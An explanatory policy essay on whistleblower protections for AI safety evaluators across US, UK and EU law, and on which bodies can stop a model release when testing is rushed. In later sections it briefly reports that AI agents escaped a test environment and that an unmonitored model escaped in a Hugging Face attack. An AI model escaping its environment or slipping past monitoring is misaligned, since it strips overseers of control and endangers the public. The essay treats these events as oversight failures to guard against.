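The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over their working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, applied this right to exit agreements. A Michigan hospital had offered severance pay to 11 employees it was dismissing if they promised to keep the terms secret and not to disparage the hospital. The board ruled that offering an agreement with such broad restrictions was unlawful, even if nobody signed it.

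The ruling has since lost some of its force. A federal appeals court upheld the result in September 2024 but declined to endorse the board's wider reasoning. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew earlier instructions to the board's offices to apply the ruling broadly. The withdrawal did not overturn the ruling, but it makes enforcement less likely. New board members also often reverse their predecessors' decisions.

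Even at full strength, the Act is poorly suited to protecting employees who warn about AI risks. It excludes supervisors, who may include the senior researchers who know most about a release decision. It also protects complaints about working conditions far better than complaints about products. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes, because the leaflets did not mention their labour dispute with the station. An evaluator who tells a reporter that her team worked through three nights to meet a launch date may have a case under the Act, but if she says only that the model is dangerous, she is in much the same position as the technicians.

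### New York's broader law

New York's Labor Law section 740, expanded in 2022, comes closer to what an AI evaluator needs. It protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger does not have to break a law or threaten a minimum number of deaths. The section covers current and former employees and individual contractors in any role, including the product engineer whom SB 53 leaves out.

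An employee may report to a supervisor or to a public body, such as a regulator, the police, a court or a legislature. Before going to a public body, she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer and give it a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step if, for instance, the danger is imminent and serious, or she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows and will not act. The section also protects people who refuse to take part in the dangerous practice, such as an evaluator whose manager asks her to sign a report calling a four-day test complete.

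If the employer retaliates, a court can order reinstatement, back pay and lawyers' fees, and can add punitive damages for malicious conduct. But the section does not expressly void confidentiality agreements. Its biggest limit for AI is geographical, because the leading American developers have most of their research staff in California.

### Section 43J in Britain

The Employment Rights Act 1996 combines both kinds of protection. Section 43J voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. Andreas Kirsch complained that his Google DeepMind agreement had no exception for protected disclosures, but the law provides one anyway. The rest of the term can remain enforceable, so section 43J would not help a former researcher who only wants to say that Google is badly run.

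Information is protected only if it tends to show one of several kinds of failure, and the worker reasonably believes that it does and that revealing it is in the public interest. IBTimes UK lists criminal offences, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health and safety among these failures. Health and safety matters most for AI because it covers dangers that break no law. The Act requires that someone's health or safety has been, is being or is likely to be endangered, and British judges have read "likely" here as more probable than not. That test is easier to meet for a faulty brake than for an AI model. An evaluator might be alarmed to find a 5% chance that a model will help to cause a mass poisoning, but she would not believe that the poisoning is likely. Her lawyer would have to argue that exposing people to such a risk already endangers them.

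The conditions become stricter as the audience widens. A worker who tells the employer needs little beyond the reasonable beliefs already described. A worker who tells a regulator must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, and the government must have listed that regulator for the subject. Britain has no single AI regulator, so an evaluator would have to find an existing body, such as the health and safety or data protection authority, whose listed subjects include her concern.

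A worker can also be protected when she talks to a journalist, which is rare in American law. She must not act for personal gain, must reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true, and must act reasonably in the circumstances. Normally, she must also have first told her employer or the regulator, or have good reason to fear that doing so would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This last requirement does not apply if the failure is exceptionally serious.

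Dismissing a worker because of a protected disclosure is automatically unfair, however short her employment. Tribunals can award compensation without a fixed cap. A dismissed employee has seven days to apply for an order that continues her contract and pay until the hearing.

### The European Union's directive and the AI Act

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law. Since 2 August 2026, article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Each member state implements the directive through its own legislation, so the details vary by country.

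To be protected, an evaluator in Europe must connect a short test to a legal duty, and this is easier there than elsewhere. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, and four weeks of testing would just meet the 20 business days in the code of practice. A developer that cut this to four days would not automatically break the law, because the code is voluntary and the company might justify a shorter test. But under the EU whistleblower directive, the evaluator needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without openly violating them.

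It protects a much wider group than SB 53 does, including former employees, job applicants, shareholders, the self-employed, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. The person must have learned of the breach through work. An outside evaluator at an organisation like METR would have a good chance of qualifying.

Staff may report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office has its own channel for such reports. The directive also protects disclosure to the press if the authorities have taken no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), if the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

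No contract can waive these rights. A disclosure does not break a confidentiality agreement or unlawfully reveal a trade secret if the person had reasonable grounds to think it was necessary to reveal a breach. If an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, her employer has to prove that the two were unconnected. These protections depend on European employment law, so a researcher in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but a European court is unlikely to reinstate her if she loses her job.

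### The proposed federal law

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would close much of the American gap. Chuck Grassley, the Republican senator who had questioned OpenAI about its agreements, introduced the bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of the following:

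- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

LawAI, a legal research organisation that supports the bill, considers its coverage of dangers that break no law the most important part. An employee would only need to reasonably believe that her report fell into one of the categories the bill covers. She could take it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member of Congress, her manager, or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem.

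The standard of "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law for government employees, so courts have experience with it. In a case about Teresa Chambers, a chief of the US Park Police who had told the Washington Post that she had too few officers, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. An AI evaluator could usually show that the potential harm was serious and, once a launch date was set, that it could happen soon. It would be harder to show that the harm was likely, since the complaint about a short test is that nobody measured the danger properly.

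If the employer retaliated, the employee would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury decide. She could win her job back, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal costs. The bill would also forbid employers to make her give up these rights by contract or take the dispute to arbitration first. OpenAI's 2024 exit form sent disputes to a private arbitrator, and this ban would have let a retaliation claim go to court instead.

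Under the proposed federal AI whistleblower bill, an employee may have only 90 days to file a first complaint. The complaint follows the procedure of an aviation safety law, which sets that limit, and the bill does not clearly set a longer one. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for claims, but in the bill's text that period applies to the later lawsuit. An employee who took six months to find a lawyer might therefore be unable to sue.

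### Where the bill stands

Senator Grassley's bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, supporting the bill. Grassley has since tried two ways to bypass the slow committee process.

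In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. They also praised the amendment for covering contractors, though the original bill already did. The amendment stalled when a Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed, 50–46, on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Democrats voted against it over military action involving Iran and the bill's total cost, so their votes don't show how senators view whistleblowers.

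Legal 500 reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September. This procedure skips the usual debate and recorded vote, but a single senator can block it, and the attempt failed. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators of both parties blocking one another's requests that week, including one for a bill on children's safety online. The failed attempt is therefore weak evidence of serious opposition to this bill.

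The whistleblower bill was still pending on 5 November. At the start of December, lawmakers were negotiating what to add to the defence bill, and Lau and colleagues describe strong support in both parties for adding controls on chip exports. If the whistleblower protections do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. Grassley will lose his committee chairmanship, but the whistleblower bill has sponsors in both parties.

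### What its supporters would change

Gitau and colleagues, who work with two groups that back the bill, want Congress to fix several weaknesses in it. They object most strongly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". A government employee only has to point to a danger, but an AI employee would also have to argue that her company responded badly. Suppose an evaluator warns that four days of testing are too few, and her manager adds a fifth. The company could later argue that it responded appropriately, so the law did not protect her. The bill reduces this risk a little by requiring only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, but no court has yet defined an appropriate response.

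The bill also has a gap in its coverage of outside evaluators. METR's staff, for example, are neither employees nor contractors under the bill of the developer whose model they test. If OpenAI cut off one of them for telling a regulator about a short test, the bill would probably not help her. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill's protection to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

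They also want the bill to mention equity. Median pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, and roughly half of that is equity. For an engineer out of work for a year, double back pay would be about $557,000 if a court counted only cash, and about $1.1 million if it also counted equity. Courts disagree about whether unvested equity counts. Staff on work visas risk even more, because they can lose the right to stay in the country if they are dismissed. The bill does not address immigration status.

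As drafted, the bill stops an employer from using a confidentiality agreement against someone who has made a protected report, but it lets the employer keep a clause in the contract that could scare employees out of reporting. Gitau and colleagues propose banning such clauses, on the model of Rule 21F-17, because many employees will never learn that a clause is unenforceable. This is the most useful of their proposed changes for cases like those at OpenAI and DeepMind.

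Finally, they would protect disclosures to the press when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Federal employees already have direct protection for public disclosure in some cases, so they overstate when they call it unprecedented in the United States. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was cutting marshals from overnight flights during a hijacking alert. The court held that no statute had specifically prohibited his disclosure. Extending that protection to employees of private companies would still be a large step.

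### The case against the bill

One objection is that the bill would encourage leaks. It protects reports to any of the 535 voting members of Congress. Some of them would be tempted to publish a striking document, and few could securely store a detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards. Protecting only reports to agencies with secure systems and technical staff would reduce this risk, but it would leave an employee with fewer options if an agency were slow or friendly to the company. The bill already excludes the kind of leak that companies fear most, since it does not protect an employee who goes to a reporter.

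Companies may also worry that reports will reveal trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has let people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official if their only purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. That exception does not clearly cover a danger that is lawful. The bill would protect an employee from dismissal for reporting such a danger, but it does not say how much secret material she may include or whether she may copy documents to support her report. It covers only a "lawful act", so she and her employer could spend years in court over whether she acted lawfully. Congress could settle this by protecting the disclosure of information reasonably necessary for the report, much as the European directive does.

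A better objection is that the standard is vague. Researchers often disagree about how much testing is enough, and a manager may fear that every employee who loses such an argument will become a protected whistleblower. The bill also defines AI to include machine learning in general, so a bank with a fraud-detection program could face claims under a law that Congress designed with OpenAI in mind. Joshua Achiam's worry about trust also applies, since a colleague could take a disagreement to the government.

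Some vagueness is unavoidable, because the law has to cover dangers that nobody has described yet. California's law is more precise, but its threshold of 50 casualties leaves out a great deal. The word "specific" would exclude a general feeling that the company moves too fast, but a report that the biology tests ended before anyone had checked the most worrying results might qualify. An employer could still dismiss a protected employee for poor work if it could prove that it would have done so even if the employee had raised no concern.

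### A four-week test cut to four days

Suppose an evaluator employed by an AI developer learns that managers have cut a four-week test for biological risks to four days. Earlier results suggested that the model was close to being able to help novices make a weapon. She tells (a) her manager, (b) a regulator or (c) a journalist about the cut, and the company fires her. The table assumes that she works where each law applies and that her beliefs are reasonable.

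| Law | (a) Manager | (b) Regulator | (c) Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Protected if she believes the cut creates a danger from a catastrophic risk or breaks the company's published framework | The same, if she tells the attorney general or a federal authority | Not protected |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 and Dodd-Frank | Not protected | Protected only if she tells the SEC about a possible securities violation | Not protected |
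| Sarbanes-Oxley, listed companies only | Protected if she believes the company deceived investors about the test | The same, if she tells a federal agency | Not protected |
| National Labor Relations Act | Protected only if she acts with or for colleagues over working conditions | The same | Possibly protected, on the same condition |
| New York's section 740 | Protected if she believes the danger is substantial and specific | The same, usually after telling her employer first | Not protected |
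| UK Employment Rights Act | Protected if she believes the cut is likely to endanger someone and that reporting it is in the public interest | Protected if the regulator is listed for the subject and she believes the information is substantially true | Protected in some cases, usually after an earlier report |
| EU directive and AI Act | Protected if she believes the cut breaches the AI Act | The same | Protected if the authorities fail to act in time, the danger is imminent, or reporting to them would be useless or risky |
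| Federal bill, not yet law | Would be protected if she believes the company failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | The same | Would not be protected |

The earlier results matter a great deal to her case. Most of these laws require more than a belief that four days is less than four weeks, and without the results she could say only that. If the company had kept them from her, she might be right about the danger but unable to show that her belief was reasonable.

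No American law in the table protects an employee who tells a journalist that a model may be dangerous to the public. That helps explain why the people who described the GPT-4o and o3 tests to reporters did so anonymously. British or EU law might protect her, but she would usually have to report to her employer or the authorities first, and they could take months to answer, by which time the model would probably be on sale.

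## Who can stop a release when testing is incomplete?

When managers cut a four-week test to four days, an evaluator may care less about her legal rights than about finishing the test. At OpenAI, the chief executive or the board can order the full test. Hardly anyone outside a developer has that power. European regulators can restrict a model and a court can issue an injunction, but both are likely to act after the release.

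### How far an objection travels at OpenAI

The evaluator would normally go first to the head of her team, who can rerun a test or ask for more time. OpenAI's preparedness team raised concerns about GPT-4o's schedule with company leaders in April 2024 and got a fallback plan, but the launch date did not change.

The next step is the Safety Advisory Group. If it recommends against release, the chief executive may overrule it and accept whatever risk remains.

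The board's Safety and Security Committee ranks above the chief executive and is chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee could halt a release even if the model was below OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

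On paper, the committee has strong power to stop a release, but it can use that power only if it hears about the problem in time. It may demand reports and review decisions. The evaluator's objection can still fail to reach it, because her team leader thinks it minor or because the advisory group is short of time, as it was with GPT-4o. Employees who request the group's recommendation can find out that the chief executive overruled it, but they won't necessarily learn that the testers disagreed with the group.

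### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the safety framework. For the most serious decisions, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to choose a majority of its directors. Staff could report breaches anonymously to the officer, and complaints about the officer went to the board. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so some of these details may have changed.

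Anthropic now also publishes regular risk reports, which outsiders can challenge. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after that date.

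Google DeepMind's 2025 framework leaves the release decision to "the appropriate corporate governance body", which must find the model's safety case adequate. An earlier version named several internal councils that could fill this role. Outsiders therefore know that a committee decides, but not who sits on it or whether anyone objected. Google also published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025, on the grounds that the release was experimental.

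| | OpenAI (2025 framework) | Anthropic (2025 policy) | Google DeepMind (2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| Who else may delay | The board and its safety committee | The board, through its general authority over management | Google's senior management, through its general authority |
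| Who hears of a dissent | Staff who request the advisory group's recommendation | The officer, or the board if the complaint concerns the officer | No route described in the framework |
| What the public sees | Scope of testing, results and reasons for release | Summaries of the assessments, and risk reports since 2026 | A model card and, for some models, a fuller safety report |

None of the three commits to publishing dissent. A company can truthfully state in a system card that its safety body approved a release, even if half the testers wanted another week.

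### GPT-4 in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India, months before the model's public release. A joint Microsoft-OpenAI safety board was supposed to approve such tests first. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, says the test went ahead without its approval. Keach Hagey reports in her 2025 biography of Sam Altman that OpenAI's independent directors found out by chance, when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had raised the matter.

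The New York Times reported the claim in June 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo. A Microsoft spokesman said at the time that the tests in India had not used any OpenAI model. Microsoft later acknowledged that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the joint board had not reviewed this beforehand.

OpenAI has responded more to Toner's wider criticism than to this particular one. In May 2024 she said that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed Altman's brief removal in November 2023 and found that product safety concerns had not caused it. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the directors had to learn what had happened in India from an employee in a corridor.

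The test was small, and nobody has shown that it hurt anyone, but it is still discouraging evidence about the board's oversight. The approval rule was clear, yet a business partner bypassed it, and the directors, who had the most authority over OpenAI, did not know. Knowing would not have solved everything. When the directors dismissed Altman a year later, nearly all the staff demanded his return, and he was back within days. The present committee has the milder option of holding back one model without trying to remove the chief executive.

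### Hotlines and published policies

A board depends on the information that reaches it, so the route for complaints matters. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and has a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven developers and found that only OpenAI had made its full whistleblowing policy public, though Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. A published policy lets staff and outsiders see who receives a report and what happens when it concerns a senior executive, but it is not evidence that anyone acts on the reports.

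In 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed executives about poor monitoring. They could reach the executives without a hotline, but they lacked someone who could overrule them. For a dispute like theirs, a reporting channel that ends with the board's safety committee would be much more useful than one that ends with management.

Outside evaluators working in the building could become another channel for staff concerns, but OpenAI's current terms make that hard. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This makes them a poor first contact for an engineer with a complaint about her manager. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more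 employees.

### The evaluators promised in September

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised that OpenAI would also host evaluators, with "employee-like access". But in the negotiations that followed, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that an evaluator would take trade secrets to a rival, and one idea under discussion was to have company staff watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over whole reports.

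Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

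Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as SecureBio, need its approval to publish. The first evaluator it named, in September, was Accenture, a consulting company that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against embedding evaluators at a developer with which they have other significant business. Accenture may do careful work, but it has a reason to be lenient if it wants to keep a large partner.

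METR's separate study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research began before the September promise and gives an early indication of the drawbacks of redaction. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster.

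Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of it. They have some reason to trust METR, which accepts no payment for its evaluations and has been willing to criticize Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR published that finding while Anthropic was preparing to go public and had strong commercial reasons not to want it published.

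OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November and is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with its own assignment. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

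Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has described its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will have six weeks of access from early December, and that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. They will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, and will be able to read models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

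Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. So far, Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its promise with METR than OpenAI has with any assessor.

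An evaluator embedded at OpenAI would have seen the testing schedule for GPT-4o and could have said publicly that a week was too short. The attack on Hugging Face is the stronger case for embedding evaluators. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the danger, because it arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who asked which training and test runs OpenAI monitored might have noticed that it was not monitoring the model that later escaped.

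Transluce could not have published findings about the escaped model, because its agreement forbids it to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But the board's Safety and Security Committee will get the complete findings, and Transluce can take a dispute directly to the committee. This fixes part of what went wrong in the India case, since the directors no longer depend entirely on management for information.

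Evaluators can embarrass a company and alert its board. The published terms give Transluce no right to delay a release.

### What American rules add

The White House accord of September 2026, which the leading developers signed, includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. ITPro reports that OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for the November agreements, so it has had some effect. But the accord is voluntary, and a company that broke the pledge would face bad publicity but no legal penalty.

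Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law would not have required a second week of testing for GPT-4o unless OpenAI had promised one. It might have helped with o3 if it had been in force and OpenAI's framework had included the commitment to test fine-tuned versions. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

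In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High capability in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own aims, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The dispute shows that a developer gains an advantage by writing its own rules, because it can later explain what it meant by them.

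Illinois will require audits from 2028, four years after GPT-4o's release. An auditor with access to the records could find a test that a company promised but skipped, or a group of runs that nobody monitored. An annual audit would be a poor way to stop a particular release, though fear of the next audit might make managers more careful.

Congress may also expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits where AI systems help build their successors. The reworked FRONTIER Act would do both, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. They also describe a proposal by Leadership Now Project, a business group, to let the government halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. This would come closer to an official power to stop a release than anything in the accord or SB 53.

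### Regulators in Europe and courts in California

The European Union already has such a power, although it doesn't approve models in advance. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, conduct its own evaluations of them, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

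If a developer gave outside testers 15 days with a model like o3, the Commission could ask why it had fallen short of the 20 business days in the code of practice, but it would probably ask after the launch. The Commission's authority is less clear over a research model that never goes on sale, so the rules apply more clearly to a rushed release than to the Hugging Face attack.

California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over that attack. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, weeks before it, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. The claims rest on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine covering conduct that endangers a whole community. The complaint seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business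 Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Unless a court counted a great many violations, these penalties would have little effect on OpenAI, and an order to change how it tests models would matter far more.

*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. He has a point about the other laboratories, but it is a weak defence against the claim that OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

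Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other non-profits had asked for much more. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt further development, LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same statute as the state's first claim. A judge may well hesitate to freeze an industry under a law about business practices. A narrower order, such as one barring a company from running certain tests without monitoring, would be easier to justify and enforce.

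### Should there be a minimum testing period?

Most of these checks depend on someone judging whether testing was good enough. Compliance with a fixed minimum testing period could be checked just by comparing the date testers got the model with the date customers did. Opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have required access to models 45 days before release. The European code's period of 20 business days, about four weeks, is a more modest starting point.

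A minimum testing period would protect work that computers can't speed up, such as building a new test or reading what a model did. It would apply to every competitor, so no company would fall behind by being careful. Evaluators could also cite the rule instead of arguing with their managers about whether four days are enough.

Extra days also improve the chance of finding rare failures. In the earlier example of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, a team that does 60 runs a day would raise its chance of seeing the failure from 26% to 70% by testing for 20 days instead of five.

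But the same arithmetic supports the main objection, that the number of days is a poor measure of testing quality. A team that manages ten times as many runs a day can do more testing in five days than this one can in 20. The testers' access matters just as much. Four weeks of typing questions into a model that refuses the dangerous ones may reveal less than four days with a version that doesn't refuse and whose reasoning testers can read. A developer that disliked the rule could hand over the model and then respond slowly to testers until the required time had passed.

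Companies could also abuse the starting date of the testing period. OpenAI did not confirm which version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was final until a week after METR received its first checkpoint. If the period starts with the first checkpoint, a company can use up most of it on a version it will never release. Starting with the final checkpoint would prevent this, but every late correction would restart the wait, which could discourage a developer from fixing a safety problem found in the last week.

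Apollo's point about Hugging Face is a more fundamental objection to delaying releases. Some of the worst incidents have happened during training and testing, and a longer wait before release does not prevent those. It may also keep a dangerous model running inside the company for longer. Anthropic made a similar argument when it told Axios that keeping a model in-house does not make it safe.

These are good reasons not to rely on a minimum period alone, but they don't justify having none. A sensible rule would start the period when testers receive a version close to the final one, and would require the developer to list later changes and let testers repeat the affected tests. It would set a shorter period for minor updates and allow urgent security fixes to be released immediately. It should also specify what access testers get, since otherwise companies will give them the required time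 but little access. Even a rule that only required developers to publish how many days their internal and external tests lasted would settle arguments that now depend on anonymous sources.

A minimum testing period of 20 business days would have delayed GPT-4o by about three weeks. OpenAI could still have held its May launch with the earlier version it was keeping as a fallback.
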